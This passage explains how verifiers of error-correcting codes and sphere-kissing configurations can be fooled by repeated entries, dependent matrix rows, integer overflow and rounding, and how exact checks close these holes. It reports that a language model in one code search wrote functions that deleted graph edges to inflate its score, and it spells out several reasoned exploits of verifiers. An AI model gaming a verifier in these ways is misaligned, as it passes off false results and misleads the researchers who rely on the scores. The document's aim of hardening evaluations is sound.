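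This comparison depends on the unit of length. If every length shrinks by the same factor, the scale stays the same because it is a ratio, but the overlap area shrinks. For hexagons with side 0.05, a complete overlap would add a penalty of only about 0.0065, and the repeat would score better under the same formula. Georgiev and colleagues say they chose their penalty so that no locally optimal configuration could contain overlapping shapes. Anyone who reuses such a formula for shapes of a different size has to adjust the weight of the penalty or divide the overlap by the area of one shape.

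## Repeated codewords in error-correcting codes

Hamming distance is always a whole number and, unlike the penalty for an overlap between two shapes, doesn't depend on a unit of length. Identical words are at distance 0 and different words are at least 1 apart, so a code can't contain near-coincident words, and a verifier can compare words without a rounding tolerance. The verifier also needs no added separation margin, because the required distance d already provides one.

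The remaining step is to count the words correctly. For a written-out list, testing all pairs of positions is enough, as in the example of the 4,000-word list. But people usually describe large codes compactly, for example with a matrix or with a few starting words and a rule for generating the rest. Such a description can produce the same word twice even though no repeat is visible in the description itself.

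### A repeat hidden in a generator matrix

In a linear code, a k-bit message selects which of the generator matrix's k rows to add, with 1 + 1 = 0. If no row is a sum of other rows, the 2^k messages give 2^k different words, and the code has dimension k. Coding theorists write [n, k, d] for a linear code of length n, dimension k and minimum distance d.

Linearity makes the minimum distance much faster to compute. The distance between two words is the number of ones in their sum, called the sum's weight, and the sum of two codewords is another codeword. The minimum distance is therefore the smallest weight of any nonzero codeword. For k = 21, a program has to examine about 2.1 million words instead of 2.2 trillion pairs.

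Suppose somebody submits the rows 11100, 00111 and 11011 and claims a code of dimension 3, with eight codewords. The third row is the sum of the first two, so every word occurs twice:

| Messages | Codeword | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 000 and 111 | 00000 | 0 |
| 100 and 011 | 11100 | 3 |
| 010 and 101 | 00111 | 3 |
| 001 and 110 | 11011 | 4 |

A verifier that takes the dimension from the number of rows and ignores the zero word finds a smallest weight of 3 and wrongly certifies a [5, 3, 3] code, which cannot exist. Such a code would have eight codewords, each at least 3 apart from the others, so no word could lie within distance 1 of two of them. Each codeword has six words within distance 1 (itself and the five that differ from it in one place), so the code would need 8 × 6 = 48 different words of length 5, but there are only 32. This argument is known as the sphere-packing bound.

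For longer codes, the bound is often too weak to expose the error. Seddas, Shashkov and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Towards Better Codes*, report a [184, 21, 72] code. Appending the sum of its first two rows as a 22nd row adds no new words, so the careless verifier would report a [184, 22, 72] code. The sphere-packing bound allows one, and it would look like a clear record, since the standard tables had listed a distance of only 70 for dimension 22 even at length 188. (This loophole is derived by reasoning.)

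One remedy is to compute the rank of the matrix, which is the number of independent rows. Row reduction does this quickly, and here it gives 2. The verifier can then reject the submission or credit it with 2² = 4 words. *Computing coset leaders of binary codes* (2010) defines a linear code so that different messages must give different codewords. After the rank check, it's safe to take the minimum weight over nonzero codewords.

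The other remedy is to take the minimum over nonzero messages, as Seddas and colleagues do in their definition. The message 111 is nonzero but produces the word 00000, so the minimum is 0 and the submission fails. This is the position reading, with messages as the positions. A program that runs through all the messages can also find the rank by counting those that produce the zero word. There are exactly 2^(k − rank) of them, so a count above 1 means that some row depends on the others.

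Neither remedy works with a non-exhaustive search for light codewords. Such a search can disprove a claimed distance by finding a lighter codeword, but failing to find one doesn't prove the claim. For example, the distance routine in *Large-Language-Model Discovery of Quantum LDPC Codes through Structured Concept Evolution* (2026) returns only upper bounds.

### Orbits, cosets and products

Some good codes are nonlinear. In *Constructing Error-Correcting Binary Codes Using Transitive Permutation Groups*, Laaksonen and Östergård (2016) built record codes from orbits. An orbit is the set of words that a group of symmetries produces from one starting word. Here, the symmetries can reorder the positions and exchange 0 with 1. A group and a few starting words describe a code of length 24 and minimum distance 4 with 327,680 words. The previous record was 294,912.

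The orbit of a codeword can be smaller than the group acting on it. A word of length 6 has six rotations, but rotating 110110 gives only three different words: 110110, 011011 and 101101. Any two of them are at distance 4. A program that counts rotations reports six words at distance 4, although a code of that length and distance has at most four. Listing both 110110 and 011011 as starting words also counts words more than once, because both produce the same three words.

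Laaksonen and Östergård's method avoids both errors. They give each orbit a weight equal to its number of words, and they combine two orbits only if every word of one is at least distance d from every word of the other. If the same orbit is listed under two starting words, the two copies fail this test because they contain the same words, which are at distance 0.

Other codes are unions of cosets of a linear code K. A coset is the set of words obtained by adding one fixed word, the representative, to every word of K. Villanueva, Zeng and Pujol (2015), in *Efficient representation of binary nonlinear codes*, used this form to store the 5,983 perfect codes of length 15 in 7.5 per cent of the space that full lists would take. The size of the code is the size of K times the number of representatives, provided the cosets are all different.

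For example, let K be {00000, 11100} and take the representatives 00000, 00111 and 11011. The formula gives 2 × 3 = 6 words, but 00111 + 11100 = 11011, so the last two representatives give the same coset and the union is again the code with four words. Two cosets of K are either identical or disjoint, so a verifier only has to check whether any two representatives lie in the same coset. It can do this by computing each representative's syndrome, a short label that two words share exactly when they lie in the same coset. For this K, the label records whether the first two symbols agree, whether the second and third agree, and what the last two symbols are. Both 00111 and 11011 get the label "agree, disagree, 11".

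Unlike a linear code, a nonlinear code can have a minimum distance that differs from its minimum weight, as *A deterministic algorithm for the distance and weight distribution* (2015) points out. For example, the words 11100 and 11010 both have weight 3 but differ in only 2 positions.

The size given for a code can also become wrong when someone modifies the code. Deleting the last position of 000, 001 and 110 leaves 00, 00 and 11, so the code now has two distinct words instead of three. Villanueva and colleagues show that words merge this way only if they differ solely in the deleted position, which means the original code had minimum distance 1. When words merge, a program that reuses the old size will overstate the number of distinct codewords.

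Such errors become much larger when codes are multiplied together. *The Endless Exam* (Zhang, 2026) describes a benchmark of 69 construction problems for language models. One problem is to construct a set of words of length 24 over seven symbols arranged in a circle, where any two words must have a position at which their symbols are neither equal nor adjacent. The model Qwen3.8-27B gave a product code in which every codeword joins four words from a 343-word code of length 5 to two words from a ten-word code of length 2. The product has 343⁴ × 10² = 1,384,128,720,100 codewords, too many for any verifier to list.

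Zhang's verifier checks the small codes and multiplies their sizes. If a verifier counted one word in the 343-word code twice, it would compute 344⁴ × 10² instead of 343⁴ × 10² and overstate the size by more than 16 billion words. This loophole, too, is derived by reasoning. For constructions described by orbits, Zhang's program expands the description and counts duplicate vectors once.

### Checking large lists

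Sorting a list of codewords puts equal words next to each other, so a single pass can then find every repeat without comparing every pair. *Constructing Permutation Arrays from Groups* (2015) describes a collection of 58,227,624 orderings of 14 symbols, any two of which differ in at least five places. Checking every pair in that collection would take about 1.7 quadrillion comparisons, while sorting it takes about 1.5 billion.

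Hashing is usually faster still. The program computes a short number, or hash, from each word and compares the full words only if their hashes match. Equal words always have equal hashes, so this cannot miss a repeat. The full comparison is needed because different words can share a hash. With 32-bit hashes, about 395,000 pairs in that collection would match by chance, and a verifier that compared only the hashes would reject a correct answer.

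Sorting shows that the words are distinct, but not that they are far enough apart. For example, 01111 and 11111 differ in one place but can be far apart in a sorted list. For small distances, hashing can test both conditions at once. Two words are at least 3 apart exactly when no word lies within distance 1 of both. One code by Laaksonen and Östergård has length 17, 5,632 words and minimum distance 3. To check it, a program can generate each codeword and the 17 words that differ from it in one bit, then confirm that all 101,376 words are different. This takes far less work than measuring 15.9 million distances. It also detects a repeated codeword, because all 18 of its words appear twice.

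### Deletions, DNA strands and triples

Some channels lose symbols instead of changing them. A code corrects s deletions if no two of its words can become the same string after each loses s symbols. Weindel and Heckel (2026), in *LLM-Guided Search for Deletion-Correcting Codes*, require that "no two distinct codewords" share a common subsequence of length n − s, where n is the codeword length. A large Hamming distance does not guarantee this. For example, 1010 and 0101 differ in all four places, but both become 010 if the first loses its first symbol and the second loses its last.

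The code 0000, 0110, 1001, 1111 corrects one deletion. Deleting a symbol from 0000 gives 000, and deleting one from 1111 gives 111. The word 0110 can become 110, 010 or 011, and 1001 can become 001, 101 or 100. Every string of length 3 comes from exactly one codeword, so the receiver can always tell which word the sender used.

Hashing also works here. The program should remove repeated strings within each codeword's own results, then reject any string that occurs under two positions in the list. The first step is needed because deleting either zero from 1001 gives 101, so a program that rejects any string it has seen before will reject this correct code. The second step should compare positions rather than codewords, because a program that ignores matches between equal codewords will miss repeated codewords, however many copies the list contains.

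DNA codes add a condition that requires comparing a word with itself. DNA strands are words over A, C, G and T, where A binds to T and C binds to G. The two strands of a double helix run in opposite directions, so a strand binds to its reverse complement, which you get by replacing each letter with its partner and reading the result backwards. For example, the reverse complement of AACG is CGTT. To prevent unwanted binding, designers often require every word to differ in at least d places from the reverse complement of every word in the code, including its own.

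Looping only over positions i < j is not enough to check the reverse-complement condition, because it never compares a word with its own reverse complement. The word ACGT, for example, is its own reverse complement, so two molecules of it can bind to each other. The verifier must check ordinary distances for i < j and reverse-complement distances for every i and j, including i = j.

Whether two words count as different can also depend on how a machine reads them. AACG and CGTT differ in all four places, but they are reverse complements, the two strands of the same double-stranded DNA molecule. If the machine may read either strand and can't tell which, a code containing both includes the same molecule twice. Weindel and Heckel also searched for codes over four symbols, with DNA storage in mind. Their condition covers a single insertion, deletion or substitution but not reverse complements,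 so it does not exclude such a pair.

A trifference code is a set of words over the symbols 0, 1 and 2 in which any three words have a position where all three symbols appear. The words 00, 01, 12 and 22 form such a code. Five words of length 2 cannot, because some symbol would come first in at most one of them. Removing that word (or any word, if the symbol never comes first) would leave four words with at most two different first symbols. Any three of those four would then need three different second symbols, which is impossible because two of the four must share a second symbol.

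If a program tests every three entries in the list, it rejects the list once a second 22 is added, because 22, 22 and 00 never have three different symbols in the same position. If it skips triples with equal entries, it accepts the list and reports five words. *Polynomially Improved Lower Bounds for Trifferent Codes via Locally Sparse 3-Uniform Hypergraphs* (2026) notes that the two-symbol version of the condition holds automatically, because any two distinct binary words differ somewhere. A program that skips equal pairs would therefore accept any list of binary words.

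Mathematicians know little about how large trifference codes can be, so a false count may look plausible. *Constructions and Upper Bounds for Trifferent Codes* (Bhandari and Khetan, 2026) gives the best bounds. Up to constant factors, the maximum size for length n grows at least as fast as 1.1625ⁿ and at most as fast as 1.5ⁿ/√n. For length 64, Zhang lists an upper bound of about 372 billion words. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using code and web access, submitted a matrix with 11 independent rows, which gives 3¹¹ = 177,147 words. Adding a dependent twelfth row would triple the apparent size to 531,441, the size that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached with a genuine code. Zhang's verifier would still report 177,147 because it computes the rank.

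### Two searches guided by language models

In Weindel and Heckel's search, first released in April 2025, a language model writes only a function that ranks words, and a fixed program builds the code. The program starts with a graph containing every binary word of length n once, with an edge between two words if they can become the same string after s deletions. It repeatedly adds the highest-ranked remaining word to the code and removes that word and its neighbours from the graph, so the code can't contain a repeat.

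This protection depends on the graph staying intact. When the functions could modify the graph, the language model wrote some that deleted edges, which let conflicting words enter the same code and raise the score. Weindel and Heckel stopped this by passing the graph in a form that the functions can't change. This is a documented case of an AI system exploiting a verifier for codes, but it did not involve repeated codewords.

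Repeated functions did cause trouble, because the model kept writing ones that ranked the words identically. Without a check for this, about 66 per cent of the stored functions were duplicates, and none of three runs found the largest possible codes at every length from 6 to 11. With the check, two of three runs did. One function provably produces, at every length, the Varshamov–Tenengolts code, which is conjectured to be optimal for a single deletion. The results for two deletions were weaker. At length 18, the best function gave a code of 539 words, while a general graph solver found one of 567.

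LinCodeEvolve (Seddas et al., September 2026) searches for binary linear codes. A language model writes programs that return a generator matrix, which counts only if it is a binary k × n matrix of rank k. The evaluator then computes the exact number of codewords of each weight, and anything the program reports about its own code has no effect on the score. Codes with a larger minimum distance rank higher, and ties go to the code with fewer codewords of minimum weight.

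LinCodeEvolve's archive also has to detect when different matrices generate the same code. The rows 11100 and 00111 generate the same code as 11100 and 11011, so an archive that compared matrices entry by entry would store the code twice. LinCodeEvolve keeps one program for each distinct set of codewords. This matters in practice because the model often returned the matrix it had started from. Neither paper describes a search that submitted a code with repeated codewords.

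LinCodeEvolve found seven record codes, which improve 22 entries in the standard tables. The largest gain was at length 184 and dimension 21, where the distance rose from 69 to 72. Markus Grassl, who maintains the tables, independently checked the new codes and accepted them.

One of the seven is a [172, 21, 66] code, formed by adding two identical columns to the generator matrix of a [170, 21, 64] code. Every word of weight 64 in the shorter code gains a one in both new positions, which raises its weight to 66. A verifier that removed the second column as a duplicate would leave a code of length 171 with distance 65.

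## Deciding exactly whether two entries are the same point

A program can compare two codewords symbol by symbol. Points are harder to compare, because the same point can appear in a file in several forms, and a coordinate such as √2 has no finite decimal expansion. For an exact test, the verifier therefore first rewrites every entry in one agreed form. It then needs a proof that any two entries that still look different are different points.

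### Canonical forms

Whether two entries count as the same depends on the problem. In a kissing configuration, x and −x are the centres of two spheres on opposite sides, but in a problem about lines through the origin they give the same line. A canonical form is one agreed way of writing each object, so that equal objects are written identically.

| Object | Two ways of writing it | Canonical form |
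|---|---|---|
| Direction of an integer vector | (1, 2, 2) and (2, 4, 4) | Divide out the common factor |
| Line through the origin | (1, 2, 2) and (−1, −2, −2) | Divide out the common factor and make the first nonzero coordinate positive |
| Whole number modulo 7 | 1 and 8 | Remainder from 0 to 6 |
| Point on a torus (a unit square with opposite edges joined) | (0, 0.3) and (1, 0.3) | Reduce each coordinate to at least 0 and below 1 |
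| Fraction | 2/4 and 1/2 | Lowest terms, positive denominator |
| a + b√2 with a and b rational | (1 + √2)² and 3 + 2√2 | The pair (a, b), here (3, 2) |

A faulty canonical form can separate equal points or merge distinct ones. In C, the remainder of −1 on division by 7 is −1, not 6, so a program that compares remainders treats −1 and 6 as different even though they are equal modulo 7. Replacing every coordinate by its absolute value makes x and −x identical, but it also merges (1, 1) with (1, −1), which lie on perpendicular lines through the origin.

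Reading the file can merge points too. A double-precision number, the usual computer format for decimals, holds about 16 significant digits. The strings 0.1 and 0.10000000000000000001 differ in the twentieth decimal place, so Python's `float` converts both to the same number, while its `Fraction` type keeps them distinct. Either type is reasonable as long as the verifier uses the same loaded values for every later test. If it compares the strings to check distinctness but computes distances from doubles, the two tests apply to different lists of points.

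The safe order is to parse the entries, normalise them, put them in canonical form and then compare them. An earlier comparison misses any repeat that a later step creates. In EinsteinArena's kissing problem, for example, (1, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0) become the same point when normalised.

### Gap bounds

Integer points are easy to compare because two different ones are at least 1 apart and a program can compute their squared distance without rounding.

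Different fractions cannot be arbitrarily close together if their denominators are limited. The difference between p/q and r/s is (ps − qr)/(qs). If the fractions are different, the numerator is a nonzero integer, so they differ by at least 1/(qs). Two different fractions with denominators up to D are therefore at least 1/D² apart. This is called a gap bound, a proven lower limit on the size of a nonzero number of a given kind.

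Numbers of the form a + b√2, where a and b are integers of size at most H, also have a gap bound. Multiplying by a − b√2 gives

(a + b√2)(a − b√2) = a² − 2b².

Let a and b be integers of size at most H. The product (a + b√2)(a − b√2) = a² − 2b² is an integer, and it is zero only if a and b are both zero, because √2 is irrational. If a + b√2 is nonzero, the product is at least 1 in size. Since a − b√2 is at most (1 + √2)H in size, a + b√2 must be at least 1/((1 + √2)H) in size. For H = 99, this bound is about 0.00418, and 99 − 70√2 comes close to it at about 0.00505.

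A gap bound makes it possible to prove from an approximation whether a number is zero. Suppose that every nonzero number of a given kind has absolute value at least g, and that a program has computed a number of that kind with an error below g/2. If the computed value is at least g/2 from zero, the true number is nonzero and has the same sign. If the computed value is closer to zero, the true number has absolute value less than g, so it is exactly zero.

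More square roots make the bound weaker. For a + b√2 + c√3 + d√6, the product used in the argument has four factors, which differ in the signs of √2 and √3, and the bound falls to about 1/(287H³). Each further independent root doubles the number of factors, so the number of digits a program needs can grow exponentially with the number of roots.

Exact geometric computing uses more general bounds of this kind. Any number built from integers by arithmetic and taking roots is a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients. If the constant term is nonzero and no coefficient exceeds H in absolute value, every root is at least 1/(1 + H) from zero. If a root were closer, the other terms would sum to less than 1 in absolute value and could not cancel the constant term, which is a nonzero integer.

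Root-separation bounds also give a lower limit on the distance between two different roots of one polynomial. Kurt Mahler proved in 1964 that, for an integer polynomial of degree n without repeated roots, this distance exceeds √3/(n^((n+2)/2) L^(n−1)), where L is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients. For degree 4 and L = 10, this is about 0.000027. Such bounds are usually much smaller than the actual distance, so a program can start with a few digits and add more only while the answer is unclear. It needs the full precision mainly when the two numbers are equal.

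Squaring is sometimes enough to check an inequality exactly. One of the cosines in the 27-dimensional configuration of Ma and colleagues is (2√3 + √6)/12, which must be at most 1/2, so 2√3 + √6 must be at most 6. Squaring both sides gives 18 + 12√2 ≤ 36, or √2 ≤ 3/2, and squaring again gives 2 ≤ 9/4.

Their 1,146-sphere configuration in dimension 13 is even simpler to check because all its cosines are rational. In one version, the only cosines between different entries are −1, 0, ±1/4 and ±1/2. A repeated sphere would have cosine 1 with its copy, so this version has no repeats. The record configuration in dimension 13 has 1,154 spheres, but it has irrational cosines.

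### The integer test for 593 spheres

Google DeepMind (2025) announced that AlphaEvolve had found 593 spheres in dimension 11, one more than the previous record. Whole-number arithmetic is enough to check the result. *SMCEvolve* (2026), which takes its version of the problem from AlphaEvolve's public release, requires integer points whose smallest squared distance between any two is at least their largest squared norm, where the norm of a point is its distance from the origin. The points need not all have the same norm.

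The test relies on the following lemma. Let x₁, …, x_N be nonzero points, let M be their largest norm, and suppose that any two points at different positions in the list are at least M apart. Then rescaling each point to norm 2 gives the centres of N spheres in a kissing configuration.

To prove it, take two of the points, x and y, with norms a ≥ b. Their squared distance, a² + b² − 2x·y, is at least M², which is at least a², so 2x·y is at most b². The cosine of the angle between x and y is x·y/(ab), which is at most b/(2a) and therefore at most 1/2, so the angle is at least 60 degrees.

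On this position reading, the lemma needs no separate assumption that the points are distinct, because two copies would be at distance 0, which is less than M. The points x and 2x are also too close, since they are |x| apart and M is at least 2|x|. Moving the points to distance 2 from the origin therefore cannot merge any of them. The value reading skips equal entries, so the lemma is false for lists unless distinctness is added as a condition.

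In *GigaEvo*, Khrulkov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) require both distinct nonzero integer vectors of equal norm and the distance condition for all i ≠ j. If i and j are positions, "distinct" is redundant but harmless. Requiring the vectors to be nonzero and of equal norm excludes the origin, which the distance test alone would accept.

For 593 points there are 175,528 pairs, which a computer checks quickly. Khrulkov and colleagues use Python's own integers, which can be of any size. Fixed-size integers are dangerous here. In 64-bit arithmetic, the square of 4,000,000,000 is too large and wraps around to about −2.4 × 10¹⁸. Suppose a list contains nothing but copies of (4,000,000,000, 0, …, 0). The largest squared norm comes out negative, the smallest squared distance is 0, and 0 is larger than a negative number. The list passes even though the program compares all pairs of positions. (This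 is a loophole derived by reasoning.)

The lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary. The vectors (1, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 2) are exactly 60 degrees apart, but they fail the condition because their squared distance is 6 and the larger squared norm is 8. Doubling the first vector makes the pair pass. A verifier can also test the angle directly by accepting a pair if x·y ≤ 0 or 4(x·y)² ≤ |x|²|y|². This test also uses only integers, and it works for nonzero vectors of any length.

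### The 604-sphere configuration

The current record in dimension 11 dates from 11 April 2026, according to Together AI, the company behind EinsteinArena. Agents had reached an exact configuration of 594 spheres by rounding almost-integer inner products to integers, and later extended the approach to 604. Bianchi and colleagues give formulas for the result. Number the coordinates from 0 to 10, and let eᵢ be the vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. Group the first eight positions into the pairs (0, 6), (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 7). In the last three positions, take the vectors

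u₁ = (2, 1, 2)/3, u₂ = (2, −2, −1)/3, u₃ = (1, 2, −2)/3,

which have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another.

| Family | Vectors | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Axis vectors | ±2eᵢ for i from 0 to 7 | 16 |
| Sign vectors | ±1 in four positions and 0 elsewhere, for 30 choices of the four positions | 480 |
| Mixed vectors | ±eₐ ± e_b ± √2uⱼ, where (a, b) is one of the four pairs | 96 |
| Tail vectors | √2(±uᵢ ± uⱼ) with i < j | 12 |

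The first two families form a "backbone" of 496 vectors, so the total is 496 + 96 + 12 = 604.

Six of the 30 position sets are unions of two pairs. The other 24 each consist of three positions from different pairs and a last position, which is 8, 9 or 10. Each last position appears in eight sets. Bianchi and colleagues describe the triples without listing them, and not every choice works. Two triples with the same last position may share at most one position, and no triple may go with two different last positions. The following choice meets both conditions, where 023 stands for positions 0, 2 and 3.

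| Last position | Triples |
|---|---|
| 8 | 015, 023, 047, 127, 136, 246, 345, 567 |
| 9 | 012, 034, 057, 135, 167, 236, 247, 456 |
| 10 | 013, 027, 045, 126, 157, 234, 356, 467 |

Every vector has squared length 4, so the 60-degree condition requires the inner product of any two to be at most 2. The inner product of an axis vector with any vector from another family is at most 2, because the other vector's first eight coordinates are at most 1 in absolute value. Two sign vectors with different position sets share at most two positions, so their inner product is at most 2. If they have the same position set, they differ in at least one sign, so their inner product is at most 3 − 1 = 2.

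Among the irrational inner products, those between a mixed vector and a sign vector with one of the 24 triples come closest to 2. The triple contains at most one position from the mixed vector's pair, and that position contributes at most 1. The last three coordinates contribute at most √2 × 2/3, so the total is at most 1 + 2√2/3, or about 1.943. This is below 2 because 2√2 < 3, which follows from 8 < 9. The inner product of a tail vector and such a sign vector is at most 4√2/3, or about 1.886, which is below 2 for the same reason. In the remaining cases, the inner products are integers no larger than 2.

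A program can make the same check numerically using the gap bound. Nine times the difference between 2 and any of these inner products is a number a + b√2, where a and b are integers of absolute value at most 54. A nonzero difference is therefore at least 0.00085 in absolute value. So if a program computes an inner product with an error below 0.0004 and the result is within 0.0004 of 2, the inner product is exactly 2 and the spheres touch. This proof requires the formulas, because a list of decimals cannot contain √2 exactly.

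A list of integer vectors cannot represent the configuration exactly either, however large the integers are. The square of the cosine between two integer vectors is always rational, but one of the configuration's cosines is (1 + 2√2/3)/4, whose square is irrational.

The sum 496 + 96 + 12 counts formulas, so it equals the number of spheres only if no two formulas give the same vector. If the rule for tail vectors allowed both i < j and i > j, it would produce √2(u₁ + u₂) and √2(u₂ + u₁) as separate entries. There would then be 24 tail formulas instead of 12, giving a false total of 616.

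One way to prove that the vectors are distinct is to recover each vector's formula from its coordinates. An axis vector has a single nonzero coordinate. A sign vector has four nonzero coordinates, all ±1, and their positions and signs identify it. A mixed vector has ±1 in two of the first eight positions. Those two entries identify the pair and its signs, and the last three coordinates identify uⱼ and its sign. A tail vector is zero in the first eight positions, and it can be written as a combination of the u vectors in only one way because they are perpendicular.

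The inner products give a second proof that different formulas give different vectors. Each vector's inner product with itself is 4, so if two different formulas gave the same vector, their inner product would be 4, which exceeds the bound of 2. This proof works only if the check covers every pair of different formulas, not just every pair of different vectors.

### Certificates for millions of spheres

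In higher dimensions, the record configurations have hundreds of thousands or millions of spheres, and a new record can beat the old one by a tiny margin. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports new lower bounds in 19 different dimensions, obtained with a multi-agent AI system. In dimension 25, the bound rose from 197,579 to 197,580, so a single repeated vector would have accounted for the whole improvement.

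Many of these constructions start from a configuration in fewer dimensions, replace some of its points with several copies, and add coordinates to distinguish the copies. A small example starts with the six corners of a regular hexagon at distance 1 from the origin. Three alternate corners stay where they are, each remaining corner x becomes the two points (√3x/2, 1/2) and (√3x/2, −1/2), and the north and south poles are added. This gives 3 + 6 + 2 = 11 points on a sphere in three dimensions, any two of which are at least 60 degrees apart. A verifier that treated points from the same original corner as one point would count only 3 + 3 + 2 = 8.

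Yang and colleagues justify the count the same way as for the hexagon. The length of the original part of each vector shows whether the point is unchanged, a copy or entirely new, and the added coordinates distinguish copies of the same point.

They also recover parameters to count the 196,560 vectors of the Leech lattice configuration in dimension 24, the starting point for several of their constructions. The vectors fall into three families. The first has two coordinates equal to ±4, the second has eight equal to ±2, and the third has one equal to ±3 and 23 equal to ±1, so no vector belongs to two families. In the third family, the position of the ±3 and the signs together identify the formula. The families contain 1,104, 97,152 and 98,304 vectors, which add up to 196,560.

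The dimension-45 configuration needs a different argument because it comes from projecting vectors from dimension 48, and projection can merge different points. For example, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) both project to (1, 0) when the last coordinate is dropped. The projected vectors have squared length 23/4, and the inner product of the projections of two different vectors is at most 23/8. If two projections coincided, their inner product would be 23/4, which exceeds this bound, so none do.

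Distinctness matters in the certificate for this bound as well. Yang and colleagues prove that m distinct vectors of a certain kind guarantee at least 7,377,408 + 9m spheres, and they supply 298 of them, for a total of 7,380,090. If a verifier counted one of those vectors twice, it would add nine spheres that don't exist. (This loophole is derived by reasoning. Their program checks that the 298 vectors form the complete set of that kind.)

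Some inequalities in dimension 25 are too awkward to check with integers alone, so the program uses interval arithmetic, which computes lower and upper limits guaranteed to enclose the true value. If the upper limit for a cosine is below 1/2, the true cosine is too. But an interval of positive width is never enough to prove that a cosine is exactly 1/2, so Yang and colleagues treat the exact contacts algebraically.

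Kamenetsky (2026), in *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61*, builds on an earlier construction, using code written and run by an AI agent. The construction starts from 52,416,000 vectors in dimension 48 and a collection of 7,193 lines, each through a pair of opposite vectors. Symmetries of the lattice move this collection to t different positions. If the moved collections contain S different lines in total, the number of spheres is 52,416,000 + 2S + 2t.

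S counts distinct lines, so a line that occurs in several collections counts once. In dimension 61, t is 577, and the collections contain 4,150,361 lines counting repeats but 3,820,380 distinct ones. The correct bound is 60,057,914 spheres. Adding up the sizes of the collections would give 60,717,876, which is 659,962 too many.

Kamenetsky puts each line in canonical form by representing it with the vector whose first nonzero coordinate is positive. One symmetry of the lattice multiplies every vector by −1, which maps each line to itself. Without the canonical form, a program comparing vectors would report 7,193 new lines after applying this symmetry.

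During the search, Kamenetsky's code identifies lines by 64-bit keys, but the final verifier compares the full integer vectors after putting them in canonical form. It also checks separately that the 7,193 original lines are distinct, because the condition on inner products applies only to "distinct rows" and so would not catch a repeated row. The verifier takes the number of starting vectors, 52,416,000, from the literature instead of listing them, and also relies on the published theorem that the construction gives a valid kissing configuration.

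## Floating-point distances and rounding tolerances

Exact tests need integers or formulas, but most searches produce long decimals, and most verifiers compute distances from them in double precision. A double has 53 significant binary digits, equivalent to about 16 decimal digits. Neighbouring doubles are about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart just above 1 and half as far apart just below it. The computer rounds the result of every operation to the nearest double. An error in the sixteenth digit rarely matters by itself, but some distance formulas turn it into an error in the eighth, so the computed distance between two different points can be zero.

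### Cosines of small angles

The cosine of a small angle t, in radians, is about 1 − t²/2. For t = 10⁻⁸ this is 1 − 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, which rounds to 1 in double precision because the nearest double below 1 is 1 − 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. A program that works from cosines therefore cannot distinguish an angle below about 10⁻⁸ from zero. On a sphere the size of the Earth, two points separated by that angle are about 6 centimetres apart. In single precision, which has 24 binary digits, the limit is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, or 1.5 kilometres on the same sphere.

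Rounding has little effect on the kissing test, which compares each pairwise cosine with 1/2, the cosine of 60 degrees. Near that angle the cosine changes by about 0.87 per radian, so an error of 10⁻¹⁶ in the cosine changes the angle by only about 10⁻¹⁶ radians. The test also rejects two nearly coincident centres, because their computed cosine is about 1. Ma and colleagues say that working directly with pairwise cosines eliminates numerical instability, which is plausible for the cosines in a valid kissing configuration. Cosines are a poor choice when the verifier has to report the smallest distance or tell a near-coincident point from a repeat, because a small rounding error in a cosine near 1 can cause a much larger error in the angle.

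### One pair of points, two formulas

A common way to compute distances uses the identity

|x − y|² = |x|² + |y|² − 2x·y.

Programmers like the formula ‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x·y because a single matrix multiplication gives all the inner products. However, rounding can make the formula return zero for distinct points. Take x = (1, 0) and y = (1, 10⁻⁹). The squared norm of y is 1 + 10⁻¹⁸, which rounds to 1 in double precision, so the formula gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Subtracting the coordinates first gives a difference of (0, 10⁻⁹) up to sign, and hence the correct distance of 10⁻⁹.

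| True distance | From norms and inner product | From subtracted coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.11 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 9.88 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.00004 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |

The loss grows with the points' distance from the origin. For (1000, 0) and (1000, 10⁻⁶), the norm formula gives 0. If both points are first moved 1,000 units to the left, which does not change their true distance, the formula gives the right answer.

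The formula can also produce a negative squared distance. For (2, 2 × 10⁻⁸) and (2, 2.6 × 10⁻⁸), rounding makes it about −1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, and NumPy's square root of a negative number is NaN. As with zero vectors, the test `if d < 2: reject` then lets the pair through. Twelve spheres at the corners of an icosahedron have centres more than 2 apart, so someone could rotate the icosahedron to put one centre at (2, 2 × 10⁻⁸, 0), add another at (2, 2.6 × 10⁻⁸, 0), and claim thirteen spheres. (This loophole is derived by reasoning.) Comparing the squared distance with 4 closes the loophole, because a negative number is below 4.

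Conversely, rounding can make exact repeats look distinct. If the program adds up the terms of |x|² and x·x in different orders, the two sums may differ in the last digit, and the computed distance between a point and its copy may be 2 × 10⁻⁸. A verifier that looks for distances of exactly zero would miss the repeat.

Subtracting first avoids most of this. When two doubles are within a factor of two of each other, their difference is exact. But subtraction cannot restore digits that the computer lost when it read the file. Large integers can lose digits this way too. *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 32-35 and 37-39* (2026) has vectors with entries of around 10¹⁷, where neighbouring doubles are 16 apart, so 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁷ + 1 would load as the same number. Its checking program keeps the entries as integers and uses 128-bit arithmetic for the largest products. Very small differences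 can also be lost when they are squared. A difference of 10⁻²⁰⁰ fits in a double, but its square is too small and becomes zero. Python's `math.hypot` prevents this by rescaling the numbers before squaring them.

### Tolerance, margin and minimum improvement

Even with a good formula, the computed distance between the centers of two touching unit spheres may be 1.9999999999999998 instead of 2. Verifiers therefore often include a small tolerance to allow for rounding errors. This tolerance is easy to confuse with two other numbers in the same program.

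| Number | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding tolerance | Forgives errors in the arithmetic | About 10⁻¹⁵ for distances near 2 in double precision |
| Separation margin | States how far apart the points have to be | 2, for the centres of spheres of radius 1 |
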